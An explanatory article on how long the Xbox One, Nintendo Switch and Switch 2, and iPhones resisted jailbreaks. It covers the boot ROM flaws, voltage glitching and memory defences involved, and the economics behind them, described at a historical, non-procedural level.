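Chen's team trusted nothing outside the console's custom chip and put a separate security processor inside it. That processor starts before the main processor, then decrypts and checks the software the main processor will run. According to 3mdeb, each start-up stage can use only the keys it needs, and later stages cannot access those keys. The chip decrypts a game as it loads and re-encrypts it with a different key before sending it to memory.

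The designers also assumed that hackers would sometimes succeed. The system software sits in read-only files that each update replaces entirely, so a restart returns the console to a state Microsoft approved. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), an abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, explains that Microsoft protected each layer separately and tied it to keys that change between versions. A hacker who exploited one version, even in the hypervisor, could not use that exploit to decrypt or run the next version. The boot ROM was the exception because Microsoft could not replace it.

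Microsoft also blocked the methods hackers had used on the Xbox 360. The details about the clock and reset pin come from *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a post on the blog The CyberSec Guru that summarizes Gaasedelen's talk.

| Route into the Xbox 360 | What it gave hackers | What Microsoft did on the Xbox One |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten disc-drive software | Copied games, no unapproved code | Treated everything from the drive as untrusted |
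| Flaw in the hypervisor | Full control on two old versions | Made each layer replaceable, with changing keys |
| Test connections on the board | The same flaw without a game disc | Disabled the debugging interfaces |
| Slowed clock and reset pulse | Full control without old software | Left no way to slow the clock and no usable reset pin |

Chen had aimed only to make an attack cost more than about $600, not to make it impossible. 3mdeb notes that Microsoft chose not to worry about people who would spend thousands of dollars on the tools that chip manufacturers use for analysis. Chen described a successful attack of that sort, in which a group bought several consoles, scraped the chip away layer by layer to learn its design, and worked out where to drill to disable parts of its security. Strictly speaking, then, somebody had beaten the chip by 2019, but with a method nobody would use to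 avoid paying for games.

### Had the PlayStation 4 survived too?

Chen wrote in the abstract of his 2019 talk that every console since the first Atari had fallen to piracy, but that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had both lasted almost six years without hackers cracking them "to enable piracy or cheating". He was wrong about the PlayStation 4 but, as far as the public record shows, right about the Xbox One.

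Hackers had already published PlayStation 4 jailbreaks in 2016 and 2017. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* also dates the console's jailbreak to 2016. Both jailbreaks worked only on software that Sony had already replaced, but owners whose consoles still had that software could run what they liked. Chen's statement would be easier to defend if he had limited it to up-to-date consoles.

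### An official way in, and two unofficial ones

In 2016 Microsoft started letting any Xbox One owner switch on a developer mode and install their own apps, including emulators that play games from older consoles. Commenters on Hacker News recall paying about $20 to register, though one says it is now free. The mode did not give owners full control of the console, because the Xbox One's hypervisor keeps games and apps in separate virtual machines, each of which behaves like a computer with its own operating system. Owners' apps run in the virtual machine for apps, where they cannot take over the part that runs commercial games.

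The earliest dated exploit against the Xbox One was also limited. On March 31, 2017, three years and four months after the console's release, unknownv2 (2017), in *Microsoft Xbox One 10.0.14393.2152*, published code that ran on it through a flaw in its web browser. This counts as first code, the weakest of the four events.

In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit that went further. It started from an app in Microsoft's own store and used a memory flaw to take control of the kernel in the apps' compartment, on both the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series consoles. Headlines accurately called it a kernel exploit, but it gave less control than a kernel exploit on a PlayStation 4, which would have meant control of nearly everything, because the Xbox's hypervisor was still above that kernel and the games were in another compartment. De Meo, in *Xbox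 Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, reports that one of the exploit's developers said it was not a jailbreak, because owners could already get control of the same compartment by switching on developer mode.

Collateral Damage therefore belongs somewhere between first code and full control. Owners could download it and follow directions to explore a compartment, but not to remove the lock.

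Hobbyists copied games off the console at about the same time, by exploiting a flaw in how one commercial game handled its saved files. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) describes how Microsoft seemed to block the first copying method and hobbyists found a second, which worked on two later versions. By mid-August Microsoft had corrected the kernel flaw, removed the app from the store and blocked it on consoles. Microsoft could do all this in about a month because it could replace everything the hobbyists had reached.

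### Two faults in the boot ROM

Gaasedelen attacked the boot ROM, which Microsoft could not replace. He reasoned that "if we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything" (Pure Xbox, 2026). He presented the attack, which he called Bliss, at the security conference RE//verse in March 2026.

He began in early 2024, according to The CyberSec Guru, and had never performed a hardware glitch before. Microsoft had reviewed the boot ROM so thoroughly that he did not expect to find a programming error he could use. He planned instead to glitch the chip by lowering its voltage for a fraction of a microsecond at a chosen moment.

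The hard part was finding the right moment to glitch the chip. The boot ROM runs about 300,000 instructions, roughly half of them in 37 pauses of random length, which Microsoft added so that no step would happen at the same time twice. The console also gave no outward sign of what it was doing, so Gaasedelen measured tiny changes in the chip's power use and used an early glitch to restore diagnostic signals that Microsoft had meant to disable permanently. He also had AI tools write emulators of the boot ROM so that he could rehearse attacks on a computer.

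He needed two faults. Disturbing the processor while it copied data from storage could make it jump to his own instructions, but they were confined to a small area of memory. So he added an earlier fault that made the processor skip the step that turns on this restriction. With both faults, his instructions ran with full privileges before the console had checked any signature.

Semiconductor Engineering puts the success rate of each glitch at about 1%. If the two are independent, both succeed in about one in 10,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.01). Those odds would protect a bank account, which locks after a few wrong guesses, but a console's owner can restart it as often as he likes and can have a machine do the restarting. After 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%, and after 30,000 it is about 95%. Most of the work went into finding the right settings for the glitches,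 which took up to millions of restarts and wore out several storage chips. With those settings, The CyberSec Guru reports, the attack usually worked within one to thirty minutes.

Gaasedelen could decrypt the console's software and run unsigned code at every level. The Xbox One had lasted twelve years and almost four months before anyone gained full control of it.

But Bliss works only on the original 2013 model, and the attacker must open the console, remove components from the circuit board, and solder on wires and a microcontroller. Pure Xbox thought few owners would want to attempt it. The parts are cheap, however, and an owner who can use someone else's research might spend far less than Chen's $600. The main drawbacks would then be the time it takes and the risk of ruining the console.

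A modchip would make the attack easier still by automating the glitches. 3DTested's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* suggested a route to one, and TechSpot mentioned speculation that developers would build it. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly released one, so the attack gave full control only to people with Gaasedelen's equipment and patience. He said he was interested in repairing old consoles and preserving their games, and did not intend to help pirates.

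### Was the lock that good, or did nobody care?

Some observers credit the Xbox One's long survival less to Microsoft's engineers than to a lack of interest in attacking it. Kotaku notes that the PlayStation 4 outsold it by two to one, and 3DTested points out that most of its games are also available on PC, where they usually look better. Pirates could copy the PC versions instead. People who wanted emulators could use developer mode, which probably removed much of the motivation to attack the console, according to the YouTuber Modern Vintage Gamer, whom Kotaku cites. One Hacker News commenter called the console's unpopularity Microsoft's best security measure. Another replied that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor too and "were just outgunned". Both commenters were anonymous, and neither offered proof.

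Developer mode cannot explain why the Xbox One's security lasted through the early years, because it arrived more than two years after the console went on sale, and hackers had needed only about a year to get full control of some Xbox 360s. It also doesn't help people who want copied games. PC versions of the games do, but they were a less complete substitute for console owners who had no gaming PC or who wanted *Halo 5*, which never came out on PC.

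Lack of interest can explain why few people attacked the Xbox One, but not why their attacks fell short or took so long. Kirkpatrick and Brandt took over a kernel but still could not get into the hypervisor, because the designers had planned for a compromised kernel. Gaasedelen, an experienced security researcher, needed about two years to get through the boot ROM.

Gaasedelen did not start work on the Xbox One until it was ten years old. Voltage glitching was an established technique long before that, and Huang had warned of it in 2002. If someone of similar skill had started in 2014, the console might have lasted three or four years instead of twelve, though he would not have had AI-written emulators. The engineering probably explains why the console survived its first few years and why nobody found an easy way in. Much of the remaining time may be due more to weak demand.

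### The Xbox Series consoles

Microsoft released the Xbox Series X and Series S in November 2020. By early December 2026, six years later, no public exploit had given anyone full control of either. Collateral Damage came closest. Xbox One Research reported in August 2024 that hobbyists could use it to install their own apps on an Xbox One, but that the same apps would not start on a Series console.

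Bliss does not work on later Xbox One consoles. The CyberSec Guru reports that by the end of 2014 Microsoft had switched on circuits that detect sudden voltage drops, and that its later chips also divide the start-up between two processors. Gaasedelen suspects that the checks on those detectors might be vulnerable to a glitch, but he has no plans to try.

Weaker demand for jailbreaks may also be protecting these consoles. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, thinks hobbyists have concentrated on the PlayStation 5 partly because Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028, while Microsoft lets Xbox owners turn discs they own into digital licences. Microsoft's next console, code-named Project Helix, will combine PC and Xbox gaming. Barr warns that it could be easier to jailbreak than the PlayStation 5, though he thinks Microsoft has less reason than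 Sony to worry about piracy.

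## What did one flaw in a chip do to the Nintendo Switch, and has its successor held?

One mistake in the boot ROM let owners take full control of any Switch sold in the console's first thirteen months, and Nintendo could not fix it. The Switch 2 has done better. As of December 5, 2026, eighteen months after its release, nobody appears to have publicly shown control of its kernel, although some owners could run homebrew on a fully updated console for about three weeks that autumn.

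The Switch, released in March 2017, ran on the Tegra X1, a general-purpose processor that Nvidia also used in its television boxes and sold to other manufacturers. Microsoft had the Xbox One's chip made to its own requirements, but Nintendo bought a chip that already had a boot ROM.

### The mistake

The Tegra's boot ROM included a recovery mode, which lets a manufacturer load software over USB when the chip cannot find any that works. The mode remained in finished products but was supposed to accept only signed commands.

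Katherine Temkin, a member of the hobbyist group ReSwitched, found a vulnerability that could be exploited before the signature check and called it Fusée Gelée. Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, traced it to the code that answered routine USB requests. When a computer requests a USB device's status, it also specifies a maximum reply length. The correct reply is two bytes long, but in a few cases Nvidia's code copied as many bytes as the computer had requested, up to 65,535, into a space far too small to hold them.

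A second design decision made this much worse. The boot ROM loaded a whole program over the cable before checking its signature, and stored it right beside the memory from which the oversized copy took its data, so the extra bytes were ones the attacker had just sent. They overwrote the processor's record of which instruction to return to, and the processor ran the attacker's program instead of finishing the check. The Wii had been hacked through the same kind of overflow in a Zelda game. Modern software usually has defences that make such a mistake harder to exploit, but the Tegra's boot ROM had none, which Temkin attributed to a wish to keep the code simple and small.

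To use the flaw, an owner needed physical access to the console as it powered up. He had to force it into recovery mode and send it a program from a computer. He did not need to solder anything, but he had to repeat the process each time he turned the console on after a full shutdown. The flaw gave him control before the chip had locked away the secret keys in its fuses, so he could read those too.

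### Why Nintendo could not correct it

Nvidia had provided a way to correct small mistakes in the boot ROM. The factory can store a few patches in the chip's fuses before the device ships. But it then burns one last fuse that blocks access to the others, and after that neither the owner nor Nintendo nor Nvidia can patch the boot ROM. For consoles already sold, Temkin's report proposed only telling people about the flaw, so that they could switch to other devices if they wanted to.

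Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) cited ReSwitched's figure of 14.8 million consoles already shipped. The final number of vulnerable consoles must have been higher, because Nintendo kept selling them until it had chips without the flaw.

Nintendo could still try to detect altered consoles and ban them from online play. As Walker (2026) points out in *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One*, this mattered little to owners who kept their consoles offline.

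### Several groups, one deadline

By the time Temkin wrote the report, groups other than ReSwitched seemed to have the same exploit or an equivalent one. The group fail0verflow, which had earlier broken the PlayStation 3's security, had shown a Switch running an emulator of an older Nintendo console. Team Xecuter, a commercial group whose leaders US prosecutors later charged, had announced that it would sell a product for unlocking the Switch.

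It is not very surprising that they all found the same flaw. Temkin believed that it affected every Tegra chip before the T186, and illustrated it with an oversized reply from an older Tegra, not from a Switch. Anyone who wanted to study the Switch's boot ROM could therefore practise on another Nvidia device. The flaw was also easy to confirm, since a vulnerable chip sends back far more than the two bytes it should.

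Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker first and hold back the details until there is an update. Temkin reported the flaw to Nvidia, which warned Nintendo and other customers. But no update was coming for the consoles already sold, so waiting could help only with future ones. While the details stayed secret, the people who already had the exploit, including a group that meant to charge for it, would know more than the public. ReSwitched planned to publish the details on June 15, 2018, or sooner if another group released the exploit first.

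Temkin published sooner, on April 23, less than fourteen months after the console's release. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* quotes an email in which she said that somebody else had disclosed the flaw within the previous 24 hours, which under her agreement with Nvidia left her free to publish. She described the flaw as "one of our relevant boot ROM vulnerabilities", which suggests that her group had others. At about the same time, Fail0verflow released its own exploit and a way to start Linux, and warned that bad software could wreck a console. It had already temporarily damaged one display panel.

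So the fourteen months are the time to publication. At least two groups had full control before then, but we know how much earlier only from what they chose to show. Without a competitor, publication would have come seven weeks later.

### What Nintendo bought along with the chip

The Switch's Nvidia Tegra chip came with faulty code that Nintendo had not written, in a recovery mode that people who bought the console had no use for. Hobbyists could also practise on other Tegra devices and draw on the work that other people had already put into understanding Nvidia's products.

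The Register dates the T186 to 2016. If Temkin was right that this chip did not have the flaw, Nvidia had a boot ROM without it before the first Switch went on sale, but Nintendo's console used the older one. It isn't clear whether anyone at Nvidia had noticed the flaw or whether someone removed it by chance when rewriting the code.

A company that writes its own boot ROM can leave out code it doesn't need and decide how carefully to review the rest. Designing the chip in-house still would not have guaranteed a secure Switch, since Apple designs its own chips and the iPhone had a comparable boot ROM flaw.

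### One product, several locks

Nintendo's first fix did not require a new chip design. Temkin had recommended that the factory add a fuse patch limiting the length of the replies, and from about the middle of 2018 Nintendo sold Switches with the flaw fixed at the factory. The fixed consoles looked the same as the old ones, so buyers who wanted a vulnerable one had to compare serial numbers.

In August 2019 Nintendo replaced the standard model with one that had a newer version of the Tegra X1 and longer battery life. The handheld-only Switch Lite followed in September. The newer chip did not have the flaw, as Temkin had hoped in 2018.

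That closed the easy route, but in 2020 Team Xecuter released modchips that used fault injection to defeat the start-up checks on both the corrected and the redesigned consoles. Hobbyists later published their own design, based on a microcontroller that costs a few dollars. Even flawless USB code doesn't prevent this attack, because the modchip causes errors in the processor as it runs a check that Nvidia wrote correctly. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* reports the same kind of attack on the Tegra X2, the product name of the T186.

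| Version of the Switch | On sale from | What an owner needed for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | March 2017 | A USB cable and a computer, at every cold start |
| Original with factory patch | Mid-2018 | Very old system software or, from 2020, a soldered modchip |
| Redesigned model and Switch Lite | August and September 2019 | From 2020, a soldered modchip |
| OLED model | October 2021 | A soldered modchip, with more delicate work |

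An owner's chances of unlocking a Switch depended mostly on when he had bought it. Someone with a 2017 model could do it at home by following instructions, while someone with a 2019 model had to solder wires to tiny contacts or pay someone to do it. In 2018 and 2019, before modchips were available, most people with a console that had the corrected chip had no way to unlock it.

Nintendo reports sales by model, not by chip, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how many consoles fall into each row. But the easy ones were clearly a minority. Walker puts total Switch sales at 157 million, and 14.8 million is a little over 9% of that. Even if Nintendo sold 20 million before the factory patch, they would be only about one in eight. Nintendo never regained control of those consoles, but it sold so many others afterwards that most Switch owners never had one.

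### The Switch 2 and two exploits that stayed inside a game

The Switch 2 came out on June 5, 2025. Like the original, it uses an Nvidia Tegra chip, but TechInsights' *Nintendo Switches to a Custom NVIDIA Tegra for the Switch 2* (2026) describes this one as a custom component for Nintendo. Hobbyists therefore can't buy the same chip in a cheap television box and practise on it. A custom chip can still contain its supplier's old code, and a flaw in its boot ROM would be as permanent as the one in the original Switch. Nintendo sold 17.37 million Switch 2 consoles by the end of 2025, more than the number of original Switches that ReSwitched had called unfixable in 2018.

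No such flaw in the Switch 2 has become public. For the first sixteen months, hobbyists had userland exploits, the first of which David Buchanan showed a day after release. In July 2026 Gezine, the developer who later posted the PlayStation 5 video, announced another that ran on both the Switch and the Switch 2.

Gezine's exploit was an advance mainly because more people could have used it. Notebookcheck's *Switch 2* quotes Gezine explaining that the earlier userland exploit, known since the first day, depended on a modified save file. An owner could get that file onto the console only through Nintendo's online service, which requires the latest system software, so he would have had to install Nintendo's newest fixes before starting the attack. Gezine's method worked offline and on every version of the software released up to then.

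The exploit was still not a jailbreak. According to Digital Citizen's *Nintendo Switch 2 Gets a New Offline Userland Exploit*, an owner would need further flaws to get out of the application. Without them, the owner might run a simple emulator but could not replace the system software or start copied games.

Gezine had avoided the browser, the usual way into a console, because the Switch 2's processor has a defence called pointer authentication, which the first Switch lacked. The processor attaches a short cryptographic code to the addresses a program uses to find its next instruction. If an attacker substitutes his own address, the code does not match.

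### Nineteen days in the autumn

The first public jailbreak, in October 2026, got around that defence through games made for the first Switch, which the Switch 2 can also play. Their developers had built them for a chip without pointer authentication. Hajhamid turned to these games after attacking the browser with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which let him divert the program but not do anything useful with it. Hobbyists had long since broken the first Switch's chain of trust, so he could decrypt the games, read their code and develop his attack on an old console before trying it on the new one.

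He found a memory flaw in one program and a second one in a system service that handles files. He picked that service partly because he expected it to resemble its predecessor, whose code he could also read. The whole job took about two weeks. Nintendo had fixed the Tegra flaw in new consoles eight years earlier, but what hobbyists learned from it helped to open a machine with a different chip.

The jailbreak let owners run homebrew and alter games, but it disappeared whenever they switched the console off. Other people extended it within days. By October 26 they could copy the system software and entire games to a PC, but they still had no access to the kernel, according to Hüber in *Nintendo Switch 2*. Of the four events that people call a break, a usable tool came before any public demonstration of full control on the Switch 2, the reverse of the usual order.

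Nintendo removed the program from its online shop almost immediately. It had removed an earlier edition for the 3DS in 2016, also after hobbyists used it for an exploit. On November 10, nineteen days after news of the jailbreak broke, Nintendo released system software 23.5.0, which again limited owners of updated consoles to userland exploits. Doolan quotes the hacker OatmealDome as saying that flaws remained in at least two games, but that an attacker could no longer "escape" from a game into the system.

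Owners who had not updated kept their jailbreak, and it became more useful. On November 25, GamesRadar+'s *The era of Switch 2 piracy is here* reported that a developer called Olmectron had released a tool that converts a copied game into a program a jailbroken console can run. The tool was experimental, worked with a limited number of games and could ruin the console. Nintendo might also ban the owner from online services, and its user agreement now allows it to disable a modified Switch 2 altogether.

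GamesRadar+ expects Nintendo to have great difficulty locking hackers out again, whereas Walker had written two weeks earlier that the next way in could be many years off. They are mostly talking about different consoles. GamesRadar+ is probably right about consoles that are already hacked, because Nintendo can't force an update onto a machine that stays offline. But few more consoles can join them, since hacking one requires both old system software and a program that is no longer for sale. Those consoles should also run short of new copied games, because OatmealDome expects hackers to be unable to copy new releases, except for some cartridge games and perhaps updates released in the near future. For updated consoles, Walker's "many years" looks like a bold guess, given that one person and a coding agent needed two weeks for this one.

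## Why did iPhone jailbreaks become slower and rarer?

Experts can still jailbreak a new iPhone within hours of its release, but other owners now usually wait a year or more for a tool they can use, and owners of the newest models have none. In Steil's table of broken devices, the first iPhone, released in 2007, took 11 days to break, and the first iPad, released in 2010, took one. The iPad figure must refer to a demonstration, because the first public tool, Spirit, came out about a month later. GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release* (2026) describes a similar demonstration in October 2026 by a security team called Calif. According to AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026), however, Calif will not release a tool, and Apple was already closing the flaws in its next update.

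### From weeks to years

The table shows how long owners of Apple's newest phone waited for a public jailbreak after each major release of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Older phones often got one sooner, so they have their own column. The version numbers include versions that a tool's developers added support for after its first release.

| System and release | Newest iPhone | First public jailbreak for it | Delay | Older iPhones |
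|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2007 | The first | Early tools, July 2007 | 11 days | – |
| 2, July 2008 | 3G | PwnageTool, July 2008 (2.0) | Under three weeks | Same tool |
| 3, June 2009 | 3GS | purplera1n, July 2009 (3.0) | About two weeks | Sooner |
| 4, June 2010 | 4 | JailbreakMe 2.0, August 2010 (up to 4.0.1) | About six weeks | Sooner |
| 5, October 2011 | 4S | Absinthe, January 2012 (5.0–5.0.1) | About three months | Sooner, tethered |
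| 6, September 19, 2012 | 5 | evasi0n, February 4, 2013 (6.0–6.1.2) | 138 days | Sooner, tethered |
| 7, September 18, 2013 | 5S | evasi0n7, December 22, 2013 (7.0–7.0.6) | 95 days | Same tool |
| 8, September 17, 2014 | 6 | Pangu8, October 22, 2014 (8.0–8.1) | 35 days | Same tool |
| 9, September 16, 2015 | 6S | Pangu9, October 14, 2015 (9.0–9.1) | 28 days | Same tool |
| 10, September 13, 2016 | 7 | Yalu, December 22, 2016 (10.0.1–10.1.1) | 100 days | Same tool, some models |
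| 11, September 19, 2017 | X | LiberiOS, December 25, 2017 (11.0–11.1.2) | 97 days | Same tool |
| 12, September 17, 2018 | XS | Chimera, April 30, 2019 (12.0–12.5.7) | 225 days | Sooner |
| 13, September 19, 2019 | 11 | unc0ver, by May 23, 2020 (13.0–13.5) | At most 247 days | 52 days, up to iPhone X |
| 14, September 16, 2020 | 12 | unc0ver, February 28, 2021 (14.0–14.3) | 165 days | Sooner |
| 15, September 20, 2021 | 13 | XinaA15, December 7, 2022 (15.0–15.4.1) | 443 days | 362 days, up to iPhone X |
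| 16, September 12, 2022 | 14 | Dopamine 2, early 2024 (16.0–16.5) | Over 15 months | Sooner, iPhone 8 and X |
| 17, September 18, 2023 | 15 | Dopamine 3.0, August 7, 2026 (17.0–17.3.1) | 1,054 days | Same tool |
| 18, September 16, 2024 | 16 | None | – | 690 days, iPhone XS to 11 (18.0–18.7.1) |
| 26, September 15, 2025 | 17 | None | – | 326 days, iPhone 11 (26.0–26.0.1) |
| 27, September 14, 2026 | 18 Pro | None by December 5, 2026 | – | None |

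The delays grew unevenly. Owners of the newest phone waited four and a half months for a jailbreak of iOS 6 but only four weeks for one of iOS 9. Since iOS 15 came out in 2021, every wait on a new phone has been longer than a year.

MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* gives the figure of 326 days for iOS 26, which makes it look weaker than the two versions before it. But the same tool, Dopamine 3.0, opened all three on the same day. (In 2024 hobbyists had released partial tools for version 17.0, which could install unapproved apps and some modifications but did not control the kernel.)

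The iOS 26 jailbreak also worked on very few phones. It worked only on devices with Apple's A12 or A13 chip, from 2018 and 2019. iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026) lists the A12 phones as stopping at iOS 18, which leaves only the iPhone 11 range and the second-generation iPhone SE. Those phones also had to be running one of the first two releases of iOS 26, so their owners must have refused updates since the autumn of 2025.

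The last public jailbreak to work on both the newer iPhones and the current iOS of their time seems to have come out on May 23, 2020. *tachy0n* (Siguza, 2025) explains that it used a kernel flaw Apple had fixed in iOS 12 and accidentally reintroduced in iOS 13. A jailbreak developer called Pwn20wnd found it by checking whether old flaws still worked, and Siguza wrote the exploit. A Google researcher identified the flaw within four hours of the release, and Apple fixed it nine days later.

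In August 2026 iClarified listed no public jailbreak for any iPhone 16 or 17, but experts have built private jailbreaks. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that Calif showed a jailbreak of the iPhone 18 Pro at a conference in Paris in October. It was untethered, meaning it survives a restart without help, and WinFuture calls it the first of its kind on current Apple hardware since iOS 9. Nine days after Apple released iOS 27.2, AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) described a jailbreak that persisted after an update to that version. It worked with Lockdown Mode on, Apple's setting for people who fear targeted spyware.

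### What Apple put in the way

Apple first made it hard to return to vulnerable software. Consoles do this with fuses, but Apple does it with a server. In 2009, it began requiring iPhones to get a signature from that server before installing a version of iOS. Each signature is specific to one phone and one version, and Apple stops signing old versions after it releases new ones. Hobbyists responded by saving old signatures, so Apple had phones add a random number to each request, which made saved signatures much harder to reuse.

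In 2013 Apple added the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the keys to the owner's data. An attacker can still jailbreak the phone by taking over the main processor without compromising the Secure Enclave, but the Secure Enclave can make the jailbreak unpleasant to use. iClarified warns that owners who use one of the jailbreaks on the iPhone 8 and X have to turn off their passcode and Face ID. This is because the Secure Enclave will not unlock the owner's data if the phone has started in the way that jailbreak requires.

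Pointer authentication, which kept hobbyists out of the Switch 2's browser, arrived on the iPhone with the A12 chip in 2018, almost seven years before Nintendo's console. By then Apple was also limiting what an attacker could do with the kernel. Fröder (2025) explains in *State of iOS Jailbreaking in 2025* that the hardware keeps the kernel's code read-only and that a separate layer protects the most sensitive pages of memory. As on the PlayStation 5, controlling the kernel is no longer enough, so Fröder's own tool, Dopamine, needs one exploit to read and write the kernel's memory and another to get past the protection layer.

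This second requirement excludes most phones from Dopamine 3.0. In the *Dopamine 3.0* release notes, opa334 (Fröder's online name) says the program could already handle newer phones on versions up to the iOS 27 test releases. In practice it stops at 17.3.1, because nobody has supplied a way around the newer protection layer for version 17.4 or later.

iOS 14, in 2020, changed how the kernel arranges its memory. Many exploits depended on making the kernel free a piece of memory while something still referred to it, then filling the space with the attacker's own data. Siguza recalls that before iOS 14 the kernel sorted these pieces only by size, so an attacker's data could easily land where a sensitive object had been. Apple then gave data from outside and the kernel's own objects separate areas, and stopped reusing an object's address range for other kinds of object until the phone restarts.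 It went on to protect the particular objects that jailbreak developers had relied on. "Apple no longer just patches bugs, they patch strategies now," Siguza writes. Until then, a developer who found a new flaw could copy the second half of somebody else's exploit. Now he had to invent that part as well.

### How memory tagging works

In September 2025 Apple built another defence into the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It combines this kind of sorted memory with tags checked by the processor, according to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*. Whenever a program asks for memory, the system assigns a secret tag to the piece it receives, and the program must present the same tag each time it uses that memory. If the tags don't match, the processor blocks the access and the system can shut the program down.

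This stops two of the most common kinds of mistake. An overflow, like the one that opened the Wii, fails at the boundary between two pieces of memory because neighbouring pieces have different tags. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory that the system has given to something else. The system changes the tag when it reuses the memory, so the old tag no longer works.

Afonin (2026), in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26*, says the tags are four bits long, which allows 16 values. An attacker guessing at random would be right about once in 16 attempts, and would get three independent guesses right about once in 4,096. Those odds are better than the one in 10,000 that Gaasedelen faced on the Xbox One, and a patient owner can also restart a phone and try again. A spy has more to lose from a wrong guess, which crashes the program and leaves a record on the victim's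 phone. Tagging may therefore deter spies more than owners when an attack depends on guessing. But guessing doesn't help with a simple overflow into the next piece of memory, because its tag is always different.

The tags do not catch an overflow that stays within one piece of memory. Apple considers such flaws rare and says few of them would lead to a complete attack. Its own attack team spent five years trying to break the design. The team also tried to rebuild real spyware attacks for the protected phones but could not get any to work, even after swapping in new flaws.

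That is Apple's assessment of its own product, but Afonin's comes from Elcomsoft, which would have preferred a different result because it sells software that copies data from iPhones for investigators. In April 2026, Elcomsoft added support for iOS 26.0 and 26.0.1, using an exploit that worked on most phones that could run those versions. On an iPhone 17 running the same version of iOS, the exploit triggered the tag check, and the phone closed Elcomsoft's app. This shows the effect of one defence unusually clearly, though the test involved only an exploit that nobody had designed to get around tagging.

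Calif has since jailbroken the iPhone 18 Pro. If that phone has Memory Integrity Enforcement, which seems very likely, the defence lasted at most thirteen months before someone demonstrated a jailbreak despite it.

### checkm8 and the phones that aged out

For a while, a flaw in the boot ROM let owners of older iPhones avoid most of these defences. The hacker axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the flaw, on September 27, 2019, and a group of developers turned it into the checkra1n jailbreak in 44 days. The iPhone Wiki's *checkra1n* dates the first release to November 10 and lists support for iOS 12 and later.

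Apple could not correct the flaw, so owners of the affected phones could install security updates and still hope to jailbreak, though developers had to adapt their tools to each new version of iOS. As a result, these owners had a tool for iOS 13 after 52 days, while owners of the iPhone 11 waited longer.

Apple's new chips no longer had the checkm8 flaw by the time it was published. The last iPhones with the flaw, the iPhone 8 and X from 2017, never got iOS 17, so since September 2023 no iPhone with it has been able to run the current major version of iOS. Owners can still jailbreak these phones, and iClarified lists a working tool for iOS 16.7.16, but the phones get no new features and fewer apps support them each year.

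The next public boot ROM exploit, usbliter8, appeared in June 2026 and works on the A12 and A13 chips. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) puts the gap since the previous one at almost seven years. The Hacker News (2026) reports that usbliter8 takes less than two seconds but requires physical access to the phone and a special circuit board, and that it does not appear to work on the A14 and later chips. The researchers did not demonstrate a break of the Secure Enclave. In August, iClarified still described usbliter8 as a proof of concept, and Dopamine 3.0 supported the same chips through other flaws.

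The newest chip vulnerable to the checkm8 exploit was two years old when the exploit appeared. For usbliter8, the newest vulnerable chip was almost seven years old, and by then the affected phones were through most of their useful life.

### Stronger defences, higher prices or less demand?

Stronger defences probably explain most of the slowdown. Jailbreaks took longer to appear after Apple changed its approach in iOS 14, and on the same version of iOS, newer chips are harder to jailbreak than older ones. Elcomsoft's failure on the iPhone 17 is the best evidence, because the company had a working exploit and a commercial reason to use it.

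Still, people have wrongly declared the jailbreak dead several times. iClarified's *The 'Last Jailbreak' for iPhone May Be Ready Soon* quoted a developer who thought a jailbreak for iOS 15.2 or later was extremely unlikely on phones with an A12 or newer chip. XinaA15 eventually covered those phones up to iOS 15.4.1. In 2025 Fröder told a conference that public kernel exploitation was "as good as dead" and answered the question of when iOS 17 and 18 would get a jailbreak with "never?". The next year he released a jailbreak for both versions himself, though for iOS 18 it worked only on old phones.

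High prices are a second possible cause. A person who finds a serious flaw in an iPhone can sell it to a broker or a spyware company instead of giving it away. Apple says spyware makers use sets of exploits that cost millions of dollars. Brokers' public offers suggest that prices have risen. Zerodium offered $1 million in 2015 for a way to jailbreak iOS 9 remotely, and Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a set of iPhone flaws. What brokers actually pay is mostly secret, but both offers are far higher than Sony's top reward of $50,000 for a PlayStation flaw.

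These prices overstate what a developer gives up by releasing a jailbreak for free. A spy needs an attack that works on someone else's phone without their help, whereas an owner can unlock his own phone, install an app and try again if it crashes. The Pangu team gave away its iOS 9 jailbreak in October 2015, within weeks of Zerodium's offer. That jailbreak needed a computer and a cable, so it would not have qualified for the $1 million.

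Although the spyware trade keeps expensive flaws from hobbyists, it sometimes supplies them by accident. Dopamine 2 got past the protection layer with a flaw that spies had used in a campaign called Operation Triangulation. Fröder could use it because researchers had caught the spyware and published what they found.

Many people who could write jailbreaks now also have jobs that use those skills. Fröder works for Cellebrite, which sells phone-extraction tools to police. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3* (2026) credits a researcher from Pangu Lab, a security company that shares its name with the old jailbreak team. According to the same document, another flaw may have been used in an "extremely sophisticated" attack on particular people.

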